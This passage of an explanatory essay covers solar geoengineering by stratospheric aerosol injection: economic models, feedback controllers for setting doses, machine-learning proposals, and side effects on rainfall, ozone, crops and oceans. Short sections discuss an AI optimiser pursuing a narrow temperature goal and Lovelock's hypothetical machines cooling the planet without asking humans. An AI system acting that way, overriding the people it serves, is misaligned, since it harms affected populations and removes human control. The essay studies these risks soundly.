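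In 2011, Goes, Tuana and Keller used a modified version of DICE to compare two policies. In the first, the world cut emissions along the path that was optimal in the model. In the second, it did not cut emissions and used SAI to offset all the extra forcing, with some chance that the programme would end after fifty years. Bickel and Agrawal (2012), in *Reexamining the economics of aerosol geoengineering*, rebuilt the model and tested how much the comparison depended on the model's assumptions.

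Both teams averaged the results over 6,300 combinations of climate sensitivity, damage from warming and cost of cutting emissions. They then calculated how likely an interruption would have to be for the two policies to come out equal:

*break-even chance = (welfare with uninterrupted SAI − welfare with emissions cuts) ÷ (welfare with uninterrupted SAI − welfare with interrupted SAI)*

The top line measures what society gains by choosing stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) if nothing goes wrong, and the bottom line measures what it loses if the programme stops.

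Under the original assumptions, SAI performed worse than emissions cuts in the rebuilt model whenever the chance of interruption was above about 15%, even if the particles themselves did no harm. With no chance of interruption, it still performed worse if the side effects of using enough SAI to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide cost more than about 0.74% of world output. Goes, Tuana and Keller had put that limit at about 0.6%.

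Bickel and Agrawal showed that much of this result came from how the original study set up the choice. It assumed that a society whose SAI programme collapsed in 2065 would then do nothing about its emissions. When they let that society start cutting emissions after the collapse, the break-even chance rose from 15% to 89%. The discount rate, which sets how much less harm counts in later years, also made a large difference. With the standard DICE rate, SAI could pass the test even if everyone knew it would be interrupted and nobody would respond, provided the damage from its side effects stayed below 0.5% of world output.

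The result also depended on the time horizon. If the particles themselves caused no harm, the total cost of an SAI programme that ended in 2065 stayed below that of the best emissions policy until 2150. An optimiser that counted costs only up to 2140 would therefore have rated the SAI programme as cheaper.

The policy that Goes, Tuana and Keller compared with SAI also affected their result. It was very demanding and would have cut global emissions by 25% by 2015 and 40% by 2025, but no such cuts happened. SAI would look better against the weaker policies that governments adopt in practice. Bickel and Agrawal also note that a war that ended an SAI programme might end emissions controls as well. They do not argue for deployment, and they warn that later research may find serious drawbacks.

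Two later studies let the model combine SAI with other measures. *Solar geoengineering, uncertainty, and the price of carbon* (Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh, 2018) included harm from carbon dioxide unrelated to temperature, such as damage to the oceans. The model still used SAI, and it cut emissions less than it would have without SAI. Its carbon price was 30 to 45% lower, depending on the assumptions about SAI's costs and benefits. The result was a cooler world with more carbon dioxide in the air.

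Belaia, Moreno-Cruz and Keith (2021), in *Optimal climate policy in 3D*, added carbon removal as a third option. In their model, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) started first and carbon removal came later, eventually allowing SAI to be phased out. SAI delayed emissions cuts and reduced the amount of carbon removal. The early use of SAI depended little on the discount rate, unlike the result that Bickel and Agrawal examined.

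These models support part of the argument about badly specified goals. An optimiser with a fairly broad goal can still choose SAI, and may then accept more carbon dioxide. But the models use assumed values for SAI's side effects, which nobody has measured, and those values strongly affect the results. DICE also treats the world as a single economy. If SAI made one country richer and ruined another's harvest, the model would record only the net change. It also leaves out any objection people might have to a stranger controlling their climate.

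### Would a language model make the same mistake?

Unlike the systems in Russell's examples, current language models usually do not take their instructions literally. Someone who asks one how to stop climate change will normally get an answer that assumes people want to keep living, eating and breathing.

Training explains much of this. The models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's judgements. In a common method, people choose between two answers many times, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward for further training. This puts far more information about what people want into the goal than any designer could write by hand.

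The result is still a proxy, however, and Marklund and colleagues say their proof covers objectives learned in this way. A person comparing two answers about the climate can judge whether they are clear, balanced and sensible, but cannot see how thirty years of spraying would affect rainfall in the Sahel. Training on such judgements teaches a model what people find convincing about SAI, which may differ from what they would want if they could see the results.

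A language model can also understand the full problem and still pass on a narrow goal. Suppose an official asks it to write a program that finds the cheapest way to cool the planet by 1°C. The model might mention ocean acidity and the monsoon in its reply, then write the program as requested, which accounts only for cost and temperature. Other officials who later see only the program's output may never see the warnings.

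Little or no published research seems to exist on what language models recommend about solar geoengineering, so the claim that current models lean towards stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is a guess. Researchers could test it by giving several models the same problem in different words, for example "lowering global temperature" in some prompts and "reducing the harm from climate change" in others. They would record how often each model recommended SAI and whether it mentioned the side effects without being asked. They would also check whether new information, such as a higher chance that SAI would be stopped suddenly, changed the recommendation.

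Even if a study found that AI models often recommended SAI, this would not prove they were misaligned. Some people favour SAI after weighing its harms, usually alongside emissions cuts, while others consider the same risks and reject it. The economic models show that a careful comparison can favour SAI. An AI system that took either position might be making a reasonable judgement or repeating what it had read.

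A system's reasoning would be better evidence of what it is pursuing than its recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that investigators need to trace each failure to the goal, the learning, the execution or some combination of them. A system that recommends SAI but identifies the likely losers, and changes its recommendation when the harms turn out to be larger, is behaving like a cautious adviser. One that gives the same answer however large the harms become is probably pursuing temperature alone. The fault can also lie with the person asking, if the question is too narrow. For example, SAI may be the correct answer to "What is the cheapest way to cool the planet by one degree?"

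### Lovelock's machines

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth habitable, expected intelligent machines to look after the climate to protect themselves. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would come to think thousands of times faster than people but would still share our planet. He thought that an Earth hotter than about 50°C would destroy both them and us. Because plants and other organisms help keep the planet cool, he argued, the machines would want to preserve them and would be unlikely to go to war with humanity.

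The beings Lovelock describes have needs of their own, which happen to overlap with ours. Russell's argument doesn't require machines to have interests, because the danger comes from a goal that people gave them. A system built to minimise temperature would go on doing so whether or not heat could damage its circuits.

Even if Lovelock was right about the machines, the overlap he relied on between their interests and ours is small. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 15°C, so a limit of 50°C would allow far more warming than people could survive. The machines would also have no obvious need for the monsoon to arrive on time. If they decided the planet was getting too hot, SAI would be one of the cheapest ways to cool it, and their own interests would not require them to ask us first.

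## How an algorithm would set the dose

In climate models, a short algorithm can set the yearly dose of sulphur dioxide and hold the global temperature close to a target for decades, even when the simulated climate doesn't respond as the designers expected. But the algorithm controls only three broad temperature averages, and the weather in any one country can shift while all three stay on target. Proposals to use machine learning for finer control are at a much earlier stage.

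### Why a fixed schedule would miss

A programme could follow a schedule of doses fixed at the start. Engineers call this open-loop control, and Cavraro (2024), in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, warns that it is very sensitive to errors in the model behind the schedule. For SAI those errors are large. A schedule that aimed for 1°C of cooling and assumed 0.12°C for each million tonnes a year could deliver anything from 0.6 to 1.4°C, given Reflective's range for the cooling per tonne. The dose would also have to grow as greenhouse gases built up, and nobody knows what future emissions will be.

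A feedback controller avoids much of this problem because it raises the next year's release after a year that was too warm, whatever caused the warmth.

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering to Meet Multiple Simultaneous Climate Objectives*, tried this with SAI in a climate model, and their results also show how a schedule alone would have failed. They first used ten-year trial simulations to forecast the haze they would need, but the average haze in the forecast grew about 40% too fast. The trials also suggested that the amount of gas released at 15° south should increase steadily through the century, but the controller released very little there. Ten years is too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much, so the trials had made the southern hemisphere look far harder to cool than it was.

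### Three temperature targets

The global average is a poor target on its own. Releasing particles near the equator can hold it steady, but in models this leaves the poles too warm and tends to cool the northern hemisphere more than the southern, which can shift tropical rainfall. Kravitz and colleagues therefore controlled three quantities. In these formulas, T is the average temperature at each latitude, and each mean covers the whole surface of the Earth by area:

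*T0 = mean of T*

*T1 = mean of [T × sin(latitude)]*

*T2 = mean of [T × ½(3 sin²(latitude) − 1)]*

T0 is the ordinary global average. T1 measures the difference between the hemispheres, because its multiplier, sin(latitude), runs from −1 at the South Pole through zero at the equator to 1 at the North Pole. If the whole northern hemisphere warmed by 1°C and the southern stayed the same, T0 would rise by 0.5°C and T1 by 0.25°C. T2 measures the difference between the equator and the poles. Its multiplier is 1 at both poles, −½ at the equator and zero at about 35°, so T2 rises when the poles warm faster than the tropics. Carbon dioxide raises T0, T1 and T2.

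The targets were the model's own values for around 2020: 288.13 kelvin (about 15°C) for T0, 0.76 for T1 and −5.98 for T2. T2 is negative because the poles are colder than the tropics.

To reach them, the controller could vary the amount of sulphur dioxide injected at four latitudes (30°S, 15°S, 15°N and 30°N), about 5 km above the tropopause. Different combinations of these injections produce three patterns of haze. The first is even across the globe, the second thicker in one hemisphere, and the third thicker towards both poles. Kravitz and colleagues label the strengths of these patterns ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and measure them in units of optical depth.

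### One yearly update

The controller uses a proportional-integral rule, a standard tool in engineering. The proportional part responds to the latest year's error, meaning the gap between the temperature and its target. The integral part responds to the sum of all the errors so far, so it keeps growing for as long as the temperature stays on the same side of the target. With E for the latest error and S for the sum, the corrections to the three haze patterns are:

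*change in ℓ0 = 0.028 × (E0 + S0)*

*change in ℓ1 = 0.13 × (E1 + S1) − 0.75 × change in ℓ0*

*change in ℓ2 = 0.39 × (E2 + S2) − change in ℓ1 − change in ℓ0*

The subtracted terms account for side effects, since an even haze also alters T1 and T2. The multipliers, which engineers call gains, set how strongly the controller reacts. Higher gains would close a gap sooner but make the system less stable. Kravitz and colleagues chose gains that give a response time of about five years.

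In an invented example, the original forecast for 2030 gives ℓ0 = 0.11, ℓ1 = −0.05 and ℓ2 = 0.06, where the minus sign means more haze in the south. The planet has just been 0.2°C too warm, the yearly errors since 2020 add up to 0.3°C, and T1 and T2 have stayed exactly on target. The update then raises ℓ0 by 0.028 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.014, changes ℓ1 by −0.75 × 0.014 = −0.0105, and changes ℓ2 by 0.0105 − 0.014 = −0.0035. The new values are 0.124, −0.0605 and 0.0565.

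A second set of formulas turns haze into millions of tonnes of gas. When the haze leans south, as here, and s is the size of the lean (0.0605), they reduce to:

*30° south = 20s + 40ℓ2*

*15° south = 30(ℓ0 − s − ℓ2) + 45s*

*15° north = 30(ℓ0 − s − ℓ2)*

*30° north = 40ℓ2*

| Latitude | Forecast alone (million tonnes a year) | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30° south | 3.40 | 3.47 |
| 15° south | 2.25 | 2.93 |
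| 15° north | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 30° north | 2.40 | 2.26 |
| Total | 8.05 | 8.87 |

The total rises by about 10%. Most of the extra gas goes to 15° south, because an even haze would have cooled the north too much. Kravitz and colleagues estimated from their trials that one unit of optical depth cools the planet by about 5.3°C, so the extra 0.014 would remove about 0.07°C, roughly a third of the gap. If the planet is still too warm a year later, the same calculation, which can be done in a spreadsheet, gives a larger correction because the sum of errors has grown.

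### How well the targets held

Kravitz and colleagues ran the controller from 2020 to 2099 in a scenario with very high emissions, where the model would have warmed by almost 5°C without it. The typical (root-mean-square) departure from the target was 0.19°C for T0, 0.06°C for T1 and 0.04°C for T2. In the last year, the controller released 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, about as much as three Pinatubo eruptions.

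Other features of the climate still changed. The targets were annual averages, but near the poles the haze can reflect sunlight only in the sunlit months, while greenhouse gases warm those regions most in winter. Meeting the annual target therefore meant cooling the summers too much and the winters too little. In September, Arctic sea ice spread beyond its 2020 extent. Parts of Eurasia stayed warmer than in 2020, northern Canada became cooler, and global rainfall fell. For about 25 years, the band of heavy tropical rain also seemed to sit further south than in the run without cooling, although this result might not hold if the test were repeated. T1 was partly a stand-in for the position of that rain band, and the team concluded that anyone who cares about the band's position should control it directly.

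Nobody could use a single run to separate small regional changes like these from the model's natural swings. Two larger projects followed. In *CESM1(WACCM) Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering Large Ensemble Project* (GLENS), Tilmes, Richter and colleagues repeated the experiment many times from slightly different starting points. In *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system* (ARISE-SAI), Richter, Visioni and colleagues (2022) then tried to simulate a more plausible programme with a newer version of the model.

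| | First controlled run | GLENS | ARISE-SAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs with cooling | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Emissions | Very high | Very high | Moderate |
| Start of cooling | 2020 | 2020 | 2035 |
| Temperature goal | 2020 level | 2020 level | About 1.5°C above pre-industrial |
| Height of release | About 5 km above the tropopause | 23 to 25 km | About 21.5 km |
| Where most of the gas went | 30° north and south | 30° north and south | 15° south |

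Richter and colleagues think studies based on the final decades of GLENS probably overstate the harm from SAI, because offsetting such high emissions took a very large amount of sulphur. Their runs needed far less. Releases at 15° south grew from 0.5 million tonnes in 2035 to 6 million in 2069, and the other sites together added about 4 million by the end. The average of the ten runs stayed very close to all three targets, though individual runs strayed further. Most of the globe stayed within 0.5°C of its temperature in the reference period, 2020 to 2039. The largest exception was the North Atlantic, which remained too cool because the ocean current that carries heat there had weakened and SAI only partly restored it. North America stayed somewhat too warm.

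GLENS and ARISE-SAI had the same three kinds of target and the same four injection latitudes, but GLENS put more of the gas in the northern hemisphere and ARISE-SAI put most of it in the southern. Richter and colleagues attribute the difference to how clouds respond to carbon dioxide in the two versions of the model, to the Atlantic current and to the emissions scenarios. This is good evidence for feedback, because the method held the targets in both cases without anyone needing to know in advance which hemisphere would need more gas. It is also a warning about planning where aircraft should fly, because two versions of one model from the same research centre produced different results.

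The test conditions were still easy, however. Kravitz and colleagues designed and tested their controller in the same model, and they say that a proper check requires a different one. They had done that only in earlier, simpler experiments that dimmed the sun directly. In those experiments, one response had the opposite sign in the second model, but the controller still met its targets. In a simulation, the algorithm also receives error-free temperature readings, and every tonne of gas reaches its intended location.

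### From following targets to planning ahead

The proportional-integral rule responds to past errors. Other methods search for the best plan for the years ahead, and these can go wrong when the goal is badly specified. *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (Soldatenko and Yusupov, 2017) used a model that reduces the climate to a single temperature to calculate the haze that would return the temperature in 2100 to its 2020 level with the least effort, measured as the haze's squared reflectivity added up over the period. The optimal haze grew exponentially towards 2100, so the planet overheated in the decades before. The plan still met the goal, which specified only the temperature in 2100. Its designers could prevent this by also limiting the temperature before then.

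Cavraro suggests combining the two approaches through model predictive control. The algorithm plans several years ahead, operators carry out only the first step, and the algorithm then plans again from new measurements. This keeps an optimiser's ability to plan ahead while limiting the damage from a wrong forecast. Cavraro offers it as a framework, with SAI as one possible use.

### The machine-learning proposals

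*Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a short workshop paper by Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), went much further. It proposed training a neural network by trial and error to choose the amount of haze in each of 73 latitude bands every year. With ten possible levels in each band, there are 10⁷³ combinations to choose from. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold believed this was the first proposal to apply deep reinforcement learning to climate science.

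Trial and error takes many trials, and climate models are slow. HadCM3, the older model they chose, takes about 15 hours on one processor thread to simulate one year, so a thousand practice runs of ten years each would take 17 years. They therefore proposed an emulator, a neural network that would imitate HadCM3 in milliseconds. It would learn from 2,000 samples of HadCM3's output to predict the next year's climate, including local rainfall, from one year's temperature, sea ice, ocean heat and haze. They would then check any promising policy in HadCM3 itself or in other models.

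Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold reported some preliminary simulations but no trained policy, so their paper offers no evidence that the method would beat a proportional-integral rule. The paper also simplifies the problem in two ways that matter. Each practice run would last ten years, as long as the runs that misled Kravitz and colleagues about the Southern Ocean, and the network would set the haze directly in each band, whereas real operators could only release gas and let the winds spread it.

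*AI for Safe Climate Cooling* (Roesch, Bommer and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting NeuralGCM, a model of the atmosphere that combines physical equations with machine learning, to simulate solar geoengineering with a fraction of the usual computing power, so that risks can be assessed quickly. It also proposes using explainable AI, a set of methods for tracing how a model arrived at its output, so that experts could spot physical relationships the model had learned wrongly. The proposal does not include setting a dose, and the conference abstract gives no results.

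Any emulator is least reliable where it has no training examples. This is often tolerable in forecasting, but optimisation makes it worse, because an optimiser searches through huge numbers of plans for the one with the highest predicted score. That search favours plans the emulator wrongly scores highly as well as plans that are good. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold chose training samples in a way that made extreme patterns of haze less likely, so their emulator would be least reliable for those patterns. Checking the winning plan in a full climate model would catch some mistakes, but Kravitz and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could validate such a model for releases as large as those they studied before a deployment.

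### More outcomes than levers

Four release sites can control at most four independent quantities, but people care about thousands, from the date of the monsoon to the depth of snow in the Andes. Lee and colleagues point out in *Expanding the geoengineering design space* that gas released at any one latitude alters many of these quantities together, including sea ice, rainfall and stratospheric winds, and that the effects differ by latitude.

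The four release sites also give the algorithm less control than their number suggests, because a site cannot release a negative amount. Kravitz and colleagues met this limit before they began their simulation. They forecast that the polar pattern, ℓ2, would need to grow by 0.0102 a year, but no combination of four positive releases could produce that growth alongside the other two patterns, so they cut the figure to 0.006.

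Operators could adjust more variables by releasing gas in certain seasons or at other heights or latitudes, or by using other particles. This might help protect summer rainfall in India, for example. They still could not control the effects separately in places that share a latitude, such as northern India and the Sahara, because winds carry the haze around the globe. Kravitz and colleagues expect that SAI could not meet some goals, however many variables operators could adjust.

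### Slow oceans and noisy weather

With a response time of five years, the controller took about 15 years to settle. Over such a period, the temperature reflects old doses as much as new ones, and the oceans keep responding for decades more. A controller that reacted strongly to each year's temperature would tend to add more gas before the last increase had taken effect, and then overshoot.

The rule also cannot distinguish a wrong dose from natural variation. When El Niño warms the tropical Pacific, it raises the next release even though nothing is wrong with the programme. This does little harm to the global average because warm and cool years largely cancel out. Regional climates vary much more, which makes it difficult to establish first that something has changed and then why, a problem known as detection and attribution.

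A rough formula gives the scale of the wait. The average of several years is less noisy than a single year, and a change starts to stand out when it is about twice the remaining uncertainty. If a long earlier record exists and each year's weather is independent, then:

*years needed = (2 × typical yearly variation ÷ size of the change)²*

If a region's annual rainfall typically varies by 10% and SAI reduces it by 5%, detecting the change would take (2 × 10 ÷ 5)² = 16 years. If rainfall varies by 20%, as it may in a dry region, detection would take 64 years. Detection would be harder in practice, because greenhouse gases would also be changing the rainfall.

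Modellers get around this by simulating the same decades repeatedly. Averaging the 20 GLENS runs reduces the random variation by a factor of about 4.5, and subtracting runs without SAI isolates its effect. In the real world, there would be only one run and no version without SAI to compare it with. If the rains failed in the third year of a programme, scientists would need models to estimate how much SAI had changed the odds, and the country concerned might not trust those models.

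Kravitz and colleagues conclude that operators would have to agree in advance how far the climate may stray from each target before anyone acts. The tighter the tolerance, the longer they would have to observe before knowing whether they had met it.

### Whose climate counts

An algorithm that controls regional climates needs a rule for trading one region against another. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggested a simple one. For every cell on the map, it takes the change in rainfall and the change in temperature since pre-industrial times, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them. The algorithm's reward depends only on the cell with the largest total:

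*reward = −(largest value anywhere of [a × rainfall change + b × temperature change])*

This protects whoever is worst off, which seems fair. But the map includes the oceans, so the worst cell might be an empty stretch of the Pacific, and an improvement in Bangladesh would then count for nothing. The formula also treats extra rain in a desert as just as bad as an equal loss of rain on farmland. The ratio of *a* to *b* sets how much lost rainfall counts as much as a degree of warming, and a farmer in Niger and a city dweller in Kuwait might disagree about that. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold mention that better versions could account for population and how well each place can adapt.

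Such refinements do not remove the choice. Consider two invented plans that differ only in rainfall:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a region with 90% of the people | 4% | 8% |
| Change in a region with 10% of the people | 12% | 8% |
| Score by the worst-off region | 12% | 8% |
| Score by the average person | 4.8% | 8% |

An algorithm that minimises the worst regional change picks plan B, and one that minimises the average change per person picks plan A. More computing power or a perfect climate model would not resolve this disagreement. Even T0, T1 and T2 involve a choice of this kind, because they weight every square kilometre at a given latitude equally, whether or not anyone lives there. Kravitz and colleagues describe choosing the objectives as "a task that we are not qualified to undertake".

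### The case for a simple controller

Many of these difficulties come from asking for fine control. For broad temperature targets, engineers can argue that the simple rule is enough. It has three targets and fixed gains, and anyone can recalculate the dose by hand. Cavraro notes that the climate changes slowly enough for the main control loop to act every few months or years. A committee would therefore have time to examine each proposed dose, compare it with satellite measurements of the haze, and reject it if it looked wrong, so speed would not be a reason to hand the decision to an AI system.

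Each extra tonne cools less than the last, so the controller's corrections become weaker as releases grow, and the system becomes more stable. Kravitz and colleagues therefore did not expect the algorithm itself to fail at very large doses, though they doubted that their climate model would still be accurate at those doses.

Human reviewers would catch a faulty sensor or an absurd dose far more readily than a slow loss of rainfall in one region, because they would see the same noisy data as the algorithm. They might do worse than the algorithm if they changed the dose after every bad harvest.

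The algorithm may also be hard to keep simple. Kravitz and colleagues call it effective for the problems they studied but say that regional or seasonal targets could require more advanced methods. Governments are likely to want such targets because voters experience local weather rather than T0. Each added target would make the calculation harder for a committee to check and require another decision about which region must compromise.

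## What the cooling would change besides temperature

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could cancel the average warming from carbon dioxide, but not all of the gas's other effects. The injected droplets reflect sunlight, which arrives only by day, while carbon dioxide traps infrared day and night and also dissolves in the sea. If SAI returned the planet to its old temperature, there would be less rain, a warmer stratosphere and a more acidic ocean than before the warming. In climate models, SAI also reduces many of the harms of warming, including extreme heat, wildfires and the strength of tropical storms.

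### Less rain at the same temperature

Sunlight evaporates water that later falls as rain, so dimming sunlight slows the water cycle. Carbon dioxide warms the surface, which increases evaporation, but it also makes it harder for the air above to lose heat, which slightly reduces rainfall. SAI offsets the first effect and leaves most of the second in place.

For this reason, no dose of SAI can restore both global temperature and global rainfall. Suppose that each degree of warming from carbon dioxide adds roughly 1.5% to global rainfall and each degree of cooling from SAI removes roughly 2.5%. Two degrees of warming would add 3%, and cancelling them would remove 5%, so global rainfall would end up about 2% lower at the original temperature. The Royal Society calls the direction of this effect robust. After Pinatubo erupted, rainfall over land decreased and rivers carried less water, which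 supports the models.

Regional changes are much harder to predict. When two leading climate models simulated the same SAI programme, it nearly met its three broad temperature targets, but considerable uncertainty about regional rainfall remained. Less rain does not always mean drier soil, because evaporation falls too. SAI offsets changes in evaporation more evenly than changes in rainfall.

Monsoons matter most, because about 60% of the world's people live in the monsoon regions of the northern hemisphere. The summer monsoon brings India and West Africa around 80% of their yearly rain. It depends partly on land warming faster than the sea, which draws in moist air. The Royal Society expects SAI to weaken monsoon winds and rainfall, though in some simulations a programme balanced between the hemispheres causes no significant change over India. Warming alone is expected to make the northern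 monsoons wetter, so some of the rain SAI removed would be rain that warming had added.

### Injection in one hemisphere

The largest modelled harm comes from putting the particles in only one hemisphere. Near the equator, winds from the north and south meet and rise, producing a belt of heavy rain called the Intertropical Convergence Zone. The belt moves towards whichever hemisphere is warmer, which is why it lies further north in July than in January. If particles cool only the northern hemisphere, the air circulation carries more heat north at high altitude and more moist air south near the surface, and the rain belt moves south.

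The Sahel, the dry strip along the southern edge of the Sahara, gets its rain when the tropical rain belt is near its northern limit, so a southward shift of a few hundred kilometres can ruin the rainy season. The Sahel's drought from the 1970s to the 1990s killed up to 250,000 people and created 10 million refugees, according to Haywood, Jones and colleagues (2013) in *Asymmetric forcing from stratospheric aerosols impacts Sahelian rainfall*. In records from 1900 to 2010, they found that substantial volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere had preceded three of the four driest Sahelian summers.

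When researchers simulated releasing 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year in the northern hemisphere alone, the northern edge of the rain belt retreated by around 500 km. That is less sulphur dioxide than Reflective's figures suggest one degree of global cooling would need. In the simulations, parts of Niger, Mali, Burkina Faso, Senegal, Chad and Sudan lost 60 to 100% of their net plant growth. The Royal Society says this would probably make them uninhabitable.

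Four dry summers are a small sample, and other researchers have blamed the long drought on natural variability, overgrazing or industrial sulphur pollution. The 500 km figure also comes from one team's simulations. The direction of the shift is more certain, because theory, observations and models agree on it. *Impact of volcanic aerosol hemispheric symmetry on Sahel rainfall* (2020) calls for more accurate data on how past volcanic haze varied with latitude, which would help test the estimated size of the shift.

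Moving the programme south would change who suffers. Southern injection makes the Sahel greener in the simulations, but Haywood's team warned against judging it by the Sahel alone (University of Exeter, 2013). The rains might then fail in north-east Brazil, according to Climate News Network's *Geoengineering could cause drought in Sahel*. The number of Atlantic hurricanes rises and falls with Sahelian rain. In simulations by Jones, Haywood and colleagues, northern injection reduced the number of North Atlantic tropical storms, and southern injection increased it compared with a global programme. A government worried mainly about hurricanes might therefore prefer northern injection, even though it dries out the Sahel.

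The Royal Society also warns that marine cloud brightening over the south-east Atlantic could dry out the Amazon. SAI seems to have the opposite effect there. One study the Society cites projects more plant growth in the Amazon with SAI than with unchecked warming.

Injection balanced between the hemispheres changes the Sahel much less than northern injection does. But a northern programme could also meet a target for global average temperature, so a system scored only on that average would not be penalised for choosing one. Kravitz's controller would respond to the imbalance because it also tracks the temperature difference between the hemispheres. Even a balanced programme could become unbalanced if the countries running one half of it stopped.

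### Heat and ozone in the stratosphere

The droplets would warm the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight and infrared radiation, an effect that instruments recorded after Pinatubo erupted. Particles that enter near the equator heat the tropical stratosphere most, which increases the temperature difference between the tropics and the poles. This strengthens the winter winds that circle the Arctic and pushes Atlantic storms northwards. All six models in one comparison showed this pattern, which brings more winter rain to northern Europe and less to southern Europe.

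In two models, injecting further from the equator greatly reduces the heating there. The amount of gas also matters. In the simulations by Brody and colleagues, the programme that started ten years late produced slightly warmer winters over northern Eurasia, probably because its extra sulphur dioxide heated the stratosphere more.

Heating could also disturb the winds high above the equator, which normally switch from eastward to westward and back over about 28 months. In some models, equatorial injection slows this cycle or stops it. Forecasters use the cycle to predict seasonal weather, so losing it could make those forecasts less reliable.

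SAI would also affect the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The stratosphere still contains chlorine from chemicals that countries have phased out under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty. Most of that chlorine is in compounds that do not destroy ozone, but the droplets provide surfaces on which those compounds react to produce forms of chlorine that do. The extra heat in the stratosphere also alters ozone chemistry and the winds that carry ozone.

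Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully by mid-century, but the Royal Society says SAI could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. It also cautions that climate models represent this chemistry imperfectly. The damage would depend partly on timing. Brody and colleagues say there would be less chlorine in the stratosphere during a later programme, but the programme would also need more sulphur, which would counteract that advantage.

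### What comes back down

All the sulphur eventually returns to the surface, some of it as acid rain. The Royal Society estimates that one degree of cooling would require 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, slightly more than Reflective's figures imply. Human emissions of the gas peaked at 140 to 160 million tonnes a year in the 1980s, had fallen to about 100 million by the mid-2010s, and may fall to 50 to 70 million by 2060. Cooling the planet by one degree would therefore release at most about a tenth as much as humans emitted at the 1980s peak, but between a ninth and a third as much as they are projected to emit in 2060.

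Stratospheric sulphur would spread far more evenly than factory pollution, so more of it would land in places that are now clean. The Royal Society does not expect significant harm to ecosystems from one degree of cooling, but it bases this on a comparison of total quantities, which is a poor guide to the effects on the most sensitive lakes and soils. It adds that larger programmes would need a new assessment. Kravitz's simulation ended with 51 million tonnes a year, about as much as the low projection for all human emissions in 2060.

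The effect on air pollution at ground level appears small. Wang, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality impacts of stratospheric aerosol injections are likely small*, used a climate model to estimate deaths from fine particles and ozone. Holding warming at 1.5°C with these injections changed their estimate by about 0.4%, and individual runs ranged from −1.9% to +1.5%. Most of the change came from differences in the climate, and very little from particles settling out of the stratosphere.

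Airline passengers might breathe in more sulphuric acid from the haze than people on the ground. Airliners routinely fly at about 11 km over the Arctic, where the stratosphere begins low enough for them to pass through the haze. In *Sulfur Exposure for Airplane Passengers From Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* (2026), Robock, Duffey and colleagues used three climate models to calculate the exposure if 6 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide were released each year in each hemisphere. Cabin air would contain 5 to 45 micrograms of sulphuric acid per cubic metre on average, and some flights could have much higher levels. The guideline for an eight-hour exposure is 50 micrograms per cubic metre.

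These are calculations rather than measurements, and the team concludes that the hazard needs more research. The hazard matters most for low-altitude injection near the poles. Eos' *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Might Make Flights Smoother* describes a study suggesting that SAI could reduce turbulence.

### Light, heat and harvests

Droplets scatter part of the sunlight they don't reflect, so less of it reaches the ground in a direct beam and more arrives from all over the sky. This diffuse light reaches leaves that would otherwise be in the shade. In natural vegetation, the gain can outweigh the loss of total sunlight and increase plant growth.

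Crops may respond differently from forests because their leaves are arranged differently. In a 2018 study cited by the Royal Society, Proctor and colleagues compared sunlight measurements after volcanic eruptions and found that the change in light harmed crops. A later modelling study found little effect from diffuse light. The evidence from eruptions is closer to real conditions, but it covers only short pulses of haze.

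Besides changing light, SAI would reduce heat stress on crops while leaving carbon dioxide levels high, and high carbon dioxide helps many plants grow. In simulations, maize yields in China and wheat yields in India are higher with SAI than under unchecked warming, while Chinese rice yields change little. The Royal Society expects no significant fall in global crop production relative to a warmer world. One study disputes the general gain in plant growth, finding that cooling slows the soil processes that release the nitrogen plants need.

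The case for benefits is strongest for extremes that closely follow temperature. With a balanced programme, models show less extreme heat across most of the world than without SAI, as well as less extreme rainfall and less intense tropical storms. The number of days with moderate to extreme fire risk falls in the Amazon, southern Africa, Australia, the Mediterranean and North America. For people who work outdoors or live without air conditioning, fewer dangerously hot days could matter more than a small change in yearly rainfall.

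### The ocean

SAI would do almost nothing to stop the ocean becoming more acidic. Carbon dioxide dissolves in seawater and forms carbonic acid, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells. Land and oceans might absorb slightly more carbon on a cooler planet, but the amount left in the air would still be high. In a 2026 study of African waters, *Projected Future of African Marine Ecosystems Under Climate Change*, SAI kept surface temperature, salinity and chlorophyll (a measure of plankton) more stable, but did not significantly slow acidification or the loss of oxygen below the surface. Corals might therefore bleach less from heat but still have more difficulty building their skeletons.

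The deep ocean would also continue to warm. In Brody and colleagues' simulations, the Earth still absorbed more energy than it emitted every year, even after SAI had stopped the surface from warming. *Global and regional thermosteric and dynamic sea level change* found that the sea kept rising as the water warmed and expanded, though nearly half as fast as under moderate emissions without SAI. Ice sheets respond over centuries, and the Royal Society considers it uncertain how much of their melting SAI could prevent.

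Marine heatwaves, periods of unusually warm water, can kill sea life and strengthen hurricanes. *Climate intervention through stratospheric aerosol injection may partially mitigate marine heatwaves* (Kounta, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the ARISE-SAI simulations to compare two programmes, one that held warming at about 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels and one that lowered it to about 1.0°C. Both reduced the average intensity and duration of marine heatwaves in 2050–2069 compared with a moderate-emissions scenario without SAI.

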